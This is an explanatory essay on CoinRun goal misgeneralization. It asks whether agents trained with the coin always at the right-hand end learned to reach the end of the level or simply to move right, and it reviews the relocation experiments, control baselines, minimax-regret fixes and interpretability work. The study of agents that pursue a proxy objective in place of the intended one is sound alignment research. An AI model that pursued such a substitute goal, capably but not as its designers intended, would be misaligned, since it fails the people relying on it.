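# Whether CoinRun agents seek the end of the level or only move right

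## The game, the trained agent and four policies that fit its training

CoinRun is a side-scrolling video game in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. Researchers at OpenAI wrote it to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them and adjusts itself to receive more. AI safety researchers know the game for a 2021 experiment in which a group trained an agent on it in the ordinary way and then moved the coin. The agent mostly ran past the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. The usual account is that the agent kept its skills but had learned the wrong goal, "reach the end of the level" instead of "get the coin".

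A simpler explanation of the same run is that the agent may have learned only to move right and jump over obstacles, wherever that leads. In ordinary CoinRun, the agent would behave the same way under either explanation, because the end of the level is always on the right and the player never has to turn back. Whether any observation can distinguish the two explanations depends on details of the game and the agent, such as how much of a level the agent sees at once and whether it has memory.

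### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they did not meet in training. The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching the coin gives a fixed reward, and there is no reward for anything else, including distance covered or staying alive. Colliding with an obstacle kills the character immediately. An episode, which is one attempt at one level, ends when the character touches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

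Most later work, including the 2021 experiment, uses a revised CoinRun from Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) describe in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The hazards in this version are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. The agent receives a reward of 10 for collecting the coin.

A program builds each level from its own number, so reusing a number reproduces the same level. In the original version, the program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 at random. The difficulty controls how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how densely obstacles occur. Levels therefore vary in length, and Cobbe and colleagues put the time an optimal player needs at between 50 and 500 steps.

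At each step the agent receives a color image of 64 by 64 pixels. By default, the image is centered on the character and shows only part of the level. *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation that accompanies the code, lists an option to show the full level instead. It does not specify how much of the level the default view shows. The size of the visible region is set inside the code of the games, and is one of more than 200 settings that Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) opened to users in *C-Procgen*, a reworked edition of the games. The fraction of the level shown depends on the level's length, since a window of fixed size covers more of a short level than of a long one.

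Because the view is centered on the character, only about half the width of the image shows what lies ahead. The coin and the end wall (the wall that closes a level on the right, next to the coin) therefore come into view late and at about the same time. Most images from a long level show neither. The character's position in the image also doesn't indicate its position in the level, so an agent can recognize the far right end only by how that end looks.

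The agent chooses among 15 actions. These correspond to combinations of the left, right, up and down buttons, plus six other keys whose effects depend on the game and which do nothing in some games. The agent can move left at every step. Whether any level requires it to do so strongly affects what training could have taught, but the evidence is indirect. Procgen offers a harder "memory" variant of several games, including CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues made these variants by enlarging the worlds and removing what they call linearity constraints from level generation. This implies that ordinary levels have such constraints, with sections following one another in a line from the start to the coin. A comparison in the original CoinRun paper also supports this. In a sister game, CoinRun-Platforms, many coins are scattered over the platforms of a larger level, and the agent sometimes has to retrace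 its steps. Cobbe and colleagues gave their agents a memory for that game but not for CoinRun. It seems safe to conclude that the route to the coin in ordinary CoinRun never requires going left, though stepping back from an approaching enemy may still be useful.

To find the trivially achievable score in each Procgen game, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the image masked out. In CoinRun this blind policy scored 5 out of a possible 10, so it touched the coin in about half of all levels. It could not react to saws, enemies, the coin or the end wall. Procgen's default network has no memory, so if the blind policy used that network, it chose every action with the same fixed probabilities, presumably weighted heavily toward running and jumping to the right. In Jumper, another Procgen platform game, the layout is open and the player may have to climb or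 descend to find the target. The blind policy there scored 1 out of 10 on the hard setting. In CoinRun, an agent that keeps going right and jumping can earn about half the reward, and it needs to see hazards to earn the rest.

### The agent

Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent behind the well-known result and described it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which grew out of a research program called the AI Safety Camp. A revised version came out in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The group trained the agent on 100,000 levels at Procgen's hard setting for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Since no episode lasts more than 1,000 steps, the agent made at least 200,000 attempts, and the coin was at the right-hand end of the level in every one.

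They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The network has a single stack of image-processing layers that feeds two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each of the 15 actions, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. In each round of training, the agent plays 256 steps in each of 256 parallel copies of the game. PPO then compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted and lowering the probability of those that turned out worse. Shifting a probability past a set limit in one update brings no further gain in the training objective. PPO also adjusts the critic's estimates to better match what happened. During play, the agent chooses actions using only the actor's probabilities, so the two outputs can in principle conflict, as jbkjr and Langosco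 (2021) point out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the forum post that announced the work (jbkjr is Jack Koch's user name).

Rewards that arrive later count for slightly less. Koch and Langosco's group set the discount at 0.999 per step, so a coin that the agent touches at step *T* is worth

10 × 0.999^*T*

from the start of the episode. At step 50 that comes to about 9.5, at step 500 to about 6.1. Training thus put a mild premium on getting to the coin quickly, and the quickest way was to the right.

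Koch and colleagues based their network on an earlier system called IMPALA but left out its recurrent part, which would have carried information from one step to the next. They also did not stack frames, the common practice of showing an agent its last few images together. The resulting policy is memoryless, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current image. A single image does not show how fast the character is moving, so the first version of CoinRun painted the velocity into a corner of the picture as two small squares. The Procgen version leaves these squares out by default, which makes the game harder, but Cobbe and colleagues found that agents without memory score about as well on Procgen's ordinary levels as agents with it.

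The agent's lack of memory matters more for interpreting its behavior. Once a coin has moved off the left edge of the image, the agent has no trace of it. It cannot remember that it has already tried a route or that it is halfway through a detour. If the way forward led back to the left, up a ledge and then right again, the agent could follow it only if each image along the way made the correct next action likely. A memoryless agent can still behave as if it had a goal, but whatever guides it has to be in the current image or built into its habits.

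Some other CoinRun agents do have memory. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that includes a recurrent component of 256 units. They averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. Arguments that rely on the agent having no memory hold for Koch and Langosco's agent but not for this one.

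### What "pursuing the wrong goal" means

In their 2021 paper, Koch and colleagues define the failure using two reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each step of play, based on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The agent is trained on one reward function, *R*. When some aspect of the environment changes, the agent may earn little *R* because it can no longer play well and falls into chasms or runs into saws. It may also earn little *R* because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different objective", *R′*. Koch and colleagues call this second case an objective robustness failure, now known as goal misgeneralization. *R′*, which is inferred from the agent's behavior, is called its behavioral objective.

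The group's use of "appears" follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. They do not assume that the network contains any representation of the goal. Shah and colleagues take a similar view. They consider behavior consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, and they do not require an inner goal either. They add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the capability. They also note that the same behavior may be consistent with several goals.

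If a CoinRun agent passes the coin and ends up at the right-hand end of the level, its behavior is consistent with both "reach the end" and "get as far right as possible". Both goals differ from "touch the coin", so the case can count as goal misgeneralization under either definition even if we don't know which of them the agent learned.

### Four policies

It helps to have names for the candidates. Let *x* be the character's horizontal position, growing toward the right.

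A *coin-seeker* goes to the coin wherever it is. Its reward function is the one used in training, which gives 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else.

An *end-seeker* goes to the end of the level, which it recognizes by the end wall, from whichever side it starts. Its reward function gives 10 for arriving beside that wall, whether the wall is on the right or the left, and 0 otherwise.

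A *rightmost-seeker* gets as far right as it can. A suitable reward for each step is the change in position, *x*(next) − *x*(now), which is negative for a step to the left. Ignoring the slight discount, these rewards add up over an episode to the final position minus the starting position, because the intermediate positions cancel. So a rightmost-seeker will go left for a while if that lets it end up further right.

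A *right-mover* is defined by a rule from image to action, with no reward function. If the image shows a saw, an enemy, a gap or a crate close by, the right-mover jumps, pauses or steps back to deal with it. On every other image it presses right. It never goes left to reach a place. One could contrive a reward for each press of the right button that would make the right-mover "optimal" too, but that reward would only restate the rule. The other three policies are defined by an outcome, so they act differently when a change in the level alters the way to that outcome. The right-mover's definition instead fixes its action for each image, whatever the outcome.

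| Policy | Specified by | Goes left when |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | Reward for touching the coin | the coin lies to its left |
| End-seeker | Reward for arriving at the end wall | the end wall lies to its left |
| Rightmost-seeker | Reward for each step's gain in *x* | a detour to the left leads further right |
| Right-mover | Rule: deal with a hazard in view, otherwise press right | a hazard in view calls for a step back |

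The rightmost-seeker and the right-mover are easy to confuse because both head right and neither aims for the coin or the end wall. They behave differently in a dead end where the wall ahead is too high to jump but a ramp behind the character leads up and over it. A rightmost-seeker that can see the route turns round and takes it, whereas a right-mover keeps pressing against the wall until time runs out. The end-seeker and the rightmost-seeker behave differently when the ground continues beyond the end wall and the character can get through, or when the level ends on the left.

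Ordinary CoinRun does not distinguish these four policies. The coin lies beside the end wall, which is the furthest point to the right that the character can reach, and the way there always runs to the right. In training, touching the coin, arriving at the wall, getting as far right as possible and surviving a steady run to the right are therefore the same event. If the four policies clear hazards equally well and reach that event at the same step *T*, each earns the same discounted return, 10 × 0.999^*T*. PPO uses only the images, actions and rewards, which provide no basis for favoring one policy over the others.

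The policies can attain equal return, though for the right-mover this depends on the inference that the levels are linear. If a few of the 100,000 levels required a real detour to the left, a right-mover would fail on them and training would discourage that policy, but more weakly the rarer those levels were. The policies could also differ in small ways that don't affect the return, such as how high they are when they reach the coin.

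A known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behavior, is that many reward functions fit the same observations equally well. Koch and colleagues compare this to the agent's situation, since the agent cannot tell from its training which reward its designers meant. A person watching the trained agent faces the same difficulty. Watching it on levels that look like training levels will not reveal which of the four policies it follows, because the policies may behave identically there.

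The centered view makes the policies overlap even more. When an image shows neither the coin nor the end wall, a coin-seeker or end-seeker without memory has nothing to steer by and needs a default. The default that training rewards is to go right and deal with hazards, as a right-mover does. A trained coin-seeker or end-seeker could respond to something a right-mover ignores only in the last stretch, when the coin and the wall are in view. Real networks may also be mixtures of these policies. A memoryless policy is in effect a table from images to action probabilities, and its entries need not all fit one description. An agent might go right on most images and steer toward the end wall on the few that show it.

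### "The end of the level" and "move right" in the literature

The people who ran and discussed the experiment did not distinguish between these policies. They hardly needed to, because they were asking whether the agent had learned to go for the coin.

jbkjr and Langosco first describe the agent's behavioral objective as something like "get to the end of the level". A few paragraphs on, they sort their experiments by kind of failure, and CoinRun goes under "action space proxies", cases where an agent substitutes a simple pattern of action, "move right", for the reward. When they come to explain why training produced this policy, they write that the one that always navigates to the end of the level is simple in terms of actions: "simply move as far right as possible". The explanation begins with an end-seeker and finishes with a rightmost-seeker, and its appeal to simple actions suits a right-mover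 best. The 2021 paper by Koch and colleagues contains the same wordings, along with "reach the far right end of the level", which could describe either an end-seeker or a rightmost-seeker.

Readers divided in the same way. Jacob Hilton, one of the creators of Procgen, commented under the post that the agent is beyond doubt best described as trying to get to the end of the level. But Hilton was contrasting this with trying to get to the coin, and did not address the possibility that the agent was only moving right. Rohin Shah, in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that the agent "learns to move to the right", and in the next sentence that it runs to the rightmost end of the level. A year later, Shah and colleagues wrote that the agent in their own replication had a misgeneralized goal of reaching the end of the level, and *coinrun videos*, the web page with recordings of that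 agent, uses the same phrase. Shah thus used both descriptions for essentially the same behavior, and there is no sign that he had changed his mind about it.

The 2021 paper groups CoinRun with a maze experiment, in which the group trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agent kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. One commenter, Adam Shimi, remarked that navigating to the top right corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. He is right, and the maze agent cannot have literally learned to "move right", although the CoinRun agent could have. The maze's passages wind, so an agent that only pressed up and right would soon get stuck. To reach the corner regularly, it must sometimes move away from it, which an ordinary CoinRun level gives an agent no occasion to do.

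Koch and colleagues' reasons for expecting a substitute goal also favor some of the four policies over others. They suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a substitute if it is simpler than the true reward, or if the true reward is sparse and the substitute is dense, meaning that it rewards the agent often. Density favors the rightmost-seeker over the coin-seeker, because progress to the right accrues at nearly every step. It gives the end-seeker no advantage, because reaching the end wall and touching the coin each happen only once, at the same moment. Simplicity probably favors the right-mover, which needs to recognize neither coin nor wall. The group also proposes that training favored a positional feature, "right", over a visual one, the coin. But because the view keeps the character in the middle, the agent has to see the far right end too, so an end-seeker would have learned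 one visual feature in place of another. These are conjectures about what training tends to find, and the group offers its explanation of the CoinRun result as a hypothesis, but they make "move right" a more natural guess than "reach the end of the level", which became the standard description.

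## What happened when the coin was moved

Three research groups have trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them on levels where the coin was elsewhere. In this test, called coin relocation, all three groups found that the agents usually ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. The results differ on the smaller question of whether seeing the coin influences the agent at all.

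That point is hard to settle because agents touch many coins by accident. The route through a level passes close to many of the places where a coin can be, and an agent collects the coin by touching it. Interpreting a success rate on levels where the coin was moved therefore requires knowing how often an agent that ignores the coin would collect it anyway. The three groups estimated this differently.

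### Three relocation experiments

Koch and colleagues modified the game to place the coin at a random spot the character can reach. They counted two kinds of failure. In a failure of capability, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end. In a failure of objective, the agent reaches the end but misses the coin. They report that the agent trained only with coins at the end "generally ignores the coin completely", apart from coins it happens to run into.

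jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had published along with a study of its internals. On levels with moved coins, it ignored the coin as well. Jacob Hilton pointed out in the comments that this agent had learned on the original CoinRun, with velocity squares in its images, but was tested on the Procgen version without them, so both the images and the coin's position had changed.

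In their replication with V-MPO and a network with memory, Shah and colleagues set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, then let the coin drop until it landed on something solid. They reserved the first 10^8 − 1 level numbers for training and tested the agents on unseen levels with later numbers. For each of ten random seeds, they kept the version of the network with the highest average reward and evaluated it over 1,000 episodes. With the coin in the middle of the level, the agents typically ignored it, went to the end and scored low. Recordings of randomly selected episodes show an agent that still dodges monsters and obstacles but runs out of time without reward.

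Koch and Langosco's agent has no memory, so it might fail to turn back only because it forgets the coin. The agents with memory could in principle have remembered that they had just passed a coin, but they still carried on to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test, in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent with the original recipe, then tested it on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. It collected the coin on 59.13% of them. For comparison, they wrote a blind policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right while pressing down. That policy collected the coin on 55.50% of levels.

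The group mainly aimed to repair the failure with a proprietary method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The agent first trains in the ordinary way. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly going right, and records the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to getting to the right of the level and the other to getting the coin. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the one for the coin. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of real reward.

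This agent collected the coin on 71.70% of the 50,000 test levels. A "prudent" variant, which maximized the average of the two candidates without a human choosing between them, reached 65.42%. These scores are not fully comparable with the standard agent's, because the ACE agent had practiced on levels with moved coins and its input consists of the last two images plus a bar that encodes its action. But its score shows that many of the coins the standard agent missed could be reached.

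### How many coins an agent touches by accident

The best available comparison is the invisible-coin control, in which the agent can touch the coin but cannot see it. The agent's skill with hazards and its jumping habits stay the same, so any difference in outcome should come from seeing the coin. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than expected from their invisible-coin baseline. Shah and colleagues found that their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, and concluded that the agents hit coins at random on the way to the end.

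Part of the disagreement may lie in what each group counted. Every test episode ends in one of three ways: the agent gets the coin (probability *c*), reaches the end without it (*m*), or does neither (*f*). These add up to one:

*c* + *m* + *f* = 1

Koch and Langosco's group counted misses, *m*. The reward in the DeepMind experiment measures *c*, because the agent gets 10 for each coin and nothing for anything else. If *m* falls when the coin becomes visible, *c* may have risen, but so may *f*. An agent that hesitated near an unfamiliar sight and then died or got stuck would lower *m* without collecting more coins. A lower miss rate is therefore stronger evidence that the coin affects the agent than that it attracts the agent.

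The reward comparison is more direct, but it also has limits. If each of the ten agents played 1,000 episodes in each condition and collected about half the coins, the standard error of the average success rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or half a percentage point, and the standard error of the difference between the two conditions would be about 0.7 points. An attraction that added one coin per hundred levels would not show up. The comparison would also miss an attraction in some seeds if an aversion in others canceled it out.

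The blind policy used by Armstrong and colleagues controls for much less, because it moves in the same direction as the trained agent but lacks its ability to deal with hazards. They consider it plausible that the trained agent's lead of 3.63 points comes entirely from learning to avoid monsters and lava and to avoid getting stuck. The lead is too large to be due to chance in which levels came up. If both policies played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. To check their explanation, the group examined the agent's behavior, and they give an example in which it ends up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. This shows that the agent can ignore a visible coin, but not where the 3.63 points come from.

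There is some reason to expect hazard avoidance alone to produce a larger lead. An agent's chance of touching a coin is its chance of getting that far alive times its chance of touching the coin once there. The trained agent should be well ahead on the first factor, because on ordinary levels the blind policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained got to the coin only about half the time, whereas a trained agent does so reliably. The advantage must be smaller when many coins lie near the start, but it probably still exceeds four points. If so, the trained agent touches a smaller share of the coins it gets to than the random jumper does, perhaps because it moves through each place more quickly. An attraction to the coin could be partly making up for that loss without showing in the total, so the comparison with a blind policy gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the attraction. Hiding the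 coin from the same trained agent would be a better test, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report doing this. They do mention that their score is quite different from the one in the original paper, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed that the earlier baseline was different and found their scoring reasonable.

A slight attraction to the coin therefore remains possible, more so in Koch and Langosco's agent than in the DeepMind ones. This would not be surprising, because in training a coin was close by in the last images before every reward, so the agent may have learned small adjustments that improve its chance of contact. On a relocated level, these would appear as an occasional well-timed jump. But the attraction cannot be strong, at least in the agent Armstrong and colleagues tested. Their ACE agent collected 12.57 points more than the standard one, or about one extra coin every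 eight levels.

### Training with the coin in other places

Koch and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, and tested all of them on levels where it was always placed at random. The more often the coin was placed at random in training, the less often the agent ran to the end without getting it.

Most of the improvement came from moving the coin in just 2% of training levels. Adam Shimi, commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, noted that this cut the rate of objective failures to a third but made capability failures more frequent. He suggested that a few moved coins might teach the agent that it must do something more complicated than go right before it has learned how. A simpler explanation is that an agent that climbs or turns back for a coin spends longer among saws and enemies than one that runs straight past.

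The incentive that produced this change was tiny. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still touches 59% of moved coins, as the standard agent did in the test with 50,000 levels. If 2% of its training levels have moved coins, ignoring them costs it on average

0.02 × 0.41 × 10 ≈ 0.08

points of reward per episode, out of a possible 10. That this was enough suggests that the agent's original preference for running past the coin was weak. Ordinary training gave it no reason at all to do otherwise.

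The length of the failed episodes may have helped. If an agent runs past the coin and survives, the episode continues to the limit of 1,000 steps. If an ordinary episode takes 200 steps, the 0.8% of episodes in which the agent misses a moved coin make up about 4% of the steps it learns from. This effect depends on how CoinRun ends its episodes, so the 2% figure may not carry over to other games.

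Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be, whereas the earlier group had varied how often it was moved. They trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and found that these agents then collected coins placed anywhere. They say they sampled the coin positions in steps of 10% of the level's length. If that means the coin was at 80, 90 or 100%, about two-thirds of the training coins were short of the end.

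The centered view helps explain why agents learn a general behavior from such small displacements. In a long level, an image of a coin at the 80% mark may not include the end wall, in which case it looks much like an image of a coin near the start. An agent that has learned to act on the first image will probably act the same way on the second.

The same kinds of network can recognize and reach a coin in the middle of a level when training rewards them for it, so the agents' original failure was not due to poor perception or agility. The ACE agent is stronger evidence of this, because its extra practice amounted to only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps.

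### Why the agents did not learn to go to the coin

Koch and colleagues tentatively attribute the result to the simplicity of moving right, but they ran no experiment that varied the simplicity of the actions. Two of the general influences they list hardly apply here. One is that an agent is more likely to learn a substitute if the true reward is hard to predict without it. The other is that a larger network may do better in that case because it can model the true reward. In CoinRun, the yellow coin is easy to see and predicts the reward perfectly in training, and the group itself calls it a simple feature of the image. If simplicity decided the outcome, it must have been the simplicity of the action rather than of the object the agent had to recognize.

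Shimi raised a difficulty for this account. He suggested that the important factor may be how much simpler the substitute is than the intended goal. The larger the difference in complexity, the more well-chosen examples it should take to overcome. In CoinRun the difference is potentially large, since "always move right" is so simple, yet very few moved coins were enough to correct the agent. He did not claim that this refutes the explanation, and it doesn't, because simplicity can decide between two policies that earn exactly the same reward even if it has little effect when their rewards differ slightly. But the speed of the correction is evidence against the idea that these networks strongly resist learning about coins.

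Shimi also asked whether the moved coins were spread at random through training or came at the beginning or the end. The order in which an agent learns things could explain the result. Running and jumping to the right earns about half the available reward before the agent has learned to recognize anything, so an agent would tend to learn that first. Once it also avoids hazards, it touches the coin on nearly every training level, and learning to go toward coins would earn it almost no additional reward. On this account, the agent didn't learn to seek the coin because it had already learned to move right, whether or not seeking the coin was more complicated to learn. No one has tested this on CoinRun, but recent experiments in other games bear on it.

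### Experiments in other games

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied in general form how rare levels like those with a moved coin can be before training stops correcting the agent. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the substitute goal does badly on the true one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. Real training finds only a policy whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best possible. The researchers prove that if α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly can fall within that margin, because even if it earns nothing on the distinguishing levels, it loses at most α on average. When the coin is always at the end, α is zero, and a policy that ignores the coin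 is exactly optimal. The theorem establishes only that training may produce such a policy, and whether it does depends on what the network and the algorithm tend to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training objective to minimax regret. The regret of a policy on a level is the best expected reward possible there minus the expected reward that the policy gets. During training, an adversary picks the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that maximum as small as possible. As long as the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the coin has been moved. They prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also gets an expected reward within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels, provided it can observe the whole level. The guarantee is somewhat weaker if the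 policy sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. The method also requires correct rewards and a level generator that can place the coin away from the end, so that seeking the coin and moving right earn different rewards.

The group tested these ideas in three grid mazes, with PPO and a memoryless network similar to the one in the original CoinRun experiment. In the first maze, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and because keys are usually scarce, it can learn to collect more than it needs. Ordinary training produced the wrong behavior until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze.

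Minimax regret methods did better in most cases, but they are not yet reliable. In the corner maze, all the versions tested succeeded at a 1% share, and some succeeded at lower shares. In the key maze, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own past scores, because those scores can't show that an agent could do well on a level where it never has.

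The agents gave up the corner, which is a place, less readily than the dish, which is an object. That fits the conjecture of Koch and colleagues that training favors position over appearance, though the mazes differ in other ways too. The CoinRun result, where 2% had a large effect, is closer to the dish result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that 2% prevents the failure in CoinRun, which is a stronger claim than Shimi's reading of the same results. They also note that nobody has tried shares between zero and 2%, so the smallest share that works is unknown.

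Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the order of learning. They trained agents with PPO to find an object of a given color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested the resulting 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes for each. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

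Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value the shared feature more and the new one much less than they would have otherwise. The order-of-learning account of CoinRun depends on this kind of interference, in which what already earns the reward gets in the way of learning anything else that predicts it. However, a model that ignored the order of the two stages predicted the agents' choices nearly as well as one that included it, so order made a fairly small difference. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze, with one training run for each combination. Their agents also learned one goal after another, whereas a CoinRun agent trains on a single task throughout.

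Brown and Young also found that shape usually guided their agents' choices more than color. In an earlier experiment by Koch and colleagues, color mattered more. An agent trained to find a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Which features an agent follows seems to depend on details of the objects, the images and the network, so neither result helps much in predicting what a CoinRun agent will learn to follow. Neither study tested whether an agent had learned a direction of travel, such as "move right", instead of an object or a place.

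### Three policies with the same prediction

Moving the coin does rule out the possibility that the agent simply seeks the coin. A coin on the way to the end usually comes into view before the character reaches it, so even a coin-seeker without memory would go to it, as agents trained with varied coin positions do. The agent could still be responding to coins only when they lie beside the end wall, since it would then ignore a coin in the middle of the level.

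The other three policies would all produce the behavior the groups observed, because moving the coin doesn't move the end wall, which is still the furthest point to the right that the character can reach. If the policies handle hazards equally well and take the same route, they also touch the same coins by accident. A success rate of 59.13% is then equally likely under all three, as is a reward that stays the same when the coin disappears from view.

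## Whether clearing obstacles on new levels shows pursuit of an end

On an ordinary level, an agent that seeks the end and one that only moves right would stop in the same place, but the way the agent gets there might show which kind it is. Each test level has pits, saws and enemies in an order and at distances the agent has never met, and it adapts by jumping early or late and by landing on crates or running past them. It nearly always finishes at the right-hand end, and it keeps this skill when the coin has been moved.

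Psychologists have long taken getting around obstacles as a sign of purpose. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James writes that iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card that covers it and never go around, while Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds another way. Air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an inverted jar, but a frog trapped there swims back down and escapes under the rim. James calls the frog's behavior "the fixed end, the varying means". The CoinRun agent seems to resemble Romeo and the frog, because its jumps and timing differ on every level, nobody programmed them, and they lead to the same place each time.

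But taking varied paths to the same end does not by itself distinguish the frog from the bubbles. If someone hangs pebbles in the water, a rising bubble slips around them by a different path every time and still reaches the surface, though only an upward push and contact with whatever is in the way determine its path. The frog differs because it swims down, away from the air, in order to get to the air. An ordinary CoinRun level resembles the water with pebbles in it, because obstacles interrupt the way right but the way right always continues behind them.

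### What success on unseen levels excludes

An agent can do well in training by memorizing what to do. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels that started again from the first level after every failure. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that carried over to other levels.

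The original CoinRun paper measured how many levels it takes to get beyond this. Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh sets, and tested each agent over 10,000 episodes on levels it had not seen. They did all this with a simple network of three image-processing layers and again with the deeper IMPALA network. The percentages of levels solved were:

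| Training levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels | Three-layer network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, according to Cobbe and colleagues' summary on OpenAI's website, so each agent made roughly 2.5 million attempts. The agent trained on 100 levels played each one about 25,000 times. It solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of the new levels. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels almost never saw one twice and did equally well on old and new levels.

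These results rule out the possibility that the well-trained agents memorized a sequence of actions, because a jump timed for one level's pit would land in the pit of another level. Koch and Langosco's agent cannot have been replaying stored runs either, because it trained on 100,000 levels, far more than it takes to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones.

The results do not rule out that the agent follows general rules for reacting to hazards. "If the edge of a pit is one step ahead, jump" works for every pit in every level, including new ones, and does not depend on where the level ends. An agent that learns a few dozen such rules from many examples will produce a curve like the one in the table, since it sees hazards in new arrangements and against new backgrounds with each additional level. The deeper network's advantage, 95.9% against 78.4% with 4,000 levels,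 also makes sense if the main difficulty is recognizing what is in the image. An agent that seeks the end of the level would produce the same curve, because it needs the same rules to survive.

Cobbe and colleagues designed the Procgen games so that doing well depends mainly on spotting the important objects and "enacting appropriate low level motor responses". That is close to a description of an agent that only moves right, though it covers what the games demand rather than what any agent learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, don't treat success on new levels as evidence of a particular goal. They list varied training levels as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because without them an agent tends to memorize simple action sequences that fail after any change. In their account, clearing obstacles shows that the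 agent is capable, but evidence about its goal has to come from elsewhere.

### Making the agent blind to one hazard

If the agent's skill is a set of separate reactions, researchers should be able to remove one and leave the rest. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network compute, did this with the published CoinRun agent that also ignored moved coins. The agent had trained for about 2 billion steps and, like Koch and Langosco's agent, has no memory.

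The researchers first looked for the parts of the network that respond to particular objects. They concentrated on the third of its five image-processing layers, where they found the features easiest to interpret. Let *A*(*x*) be the activity in this layer when the input is image *x*, and let *F* be the rest of the computation, so that the critic's estimate of future reward is *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)). They divided this estimate among the units of the layer with the formula

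∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A*(*x*)) dα ⊙ *A*(*x*)

Here ∇*F* is the sensitivity of the estimate to each unit, and ⊙ multiplies the two quantities unit by unit. The integral averages the sensitivity as the activity rises from zero to its actual level, so the shares add up exactly to *V*(*x*) − *F*(0), the estimate minus what it would be if the layer's activity were zero.

They then used a standard method, non-negative matrix factorization, to combine the layer's 32 channels into a few directions, each representing a pattern of activity. To see what each direction responded to, they collected the image patches that activated it most. One direction responded to saws, another to enemies moving left, another to coins, and another to the character or an enemy moving right. A saw in view usually lowered the critic's estimate and a coin raised it.

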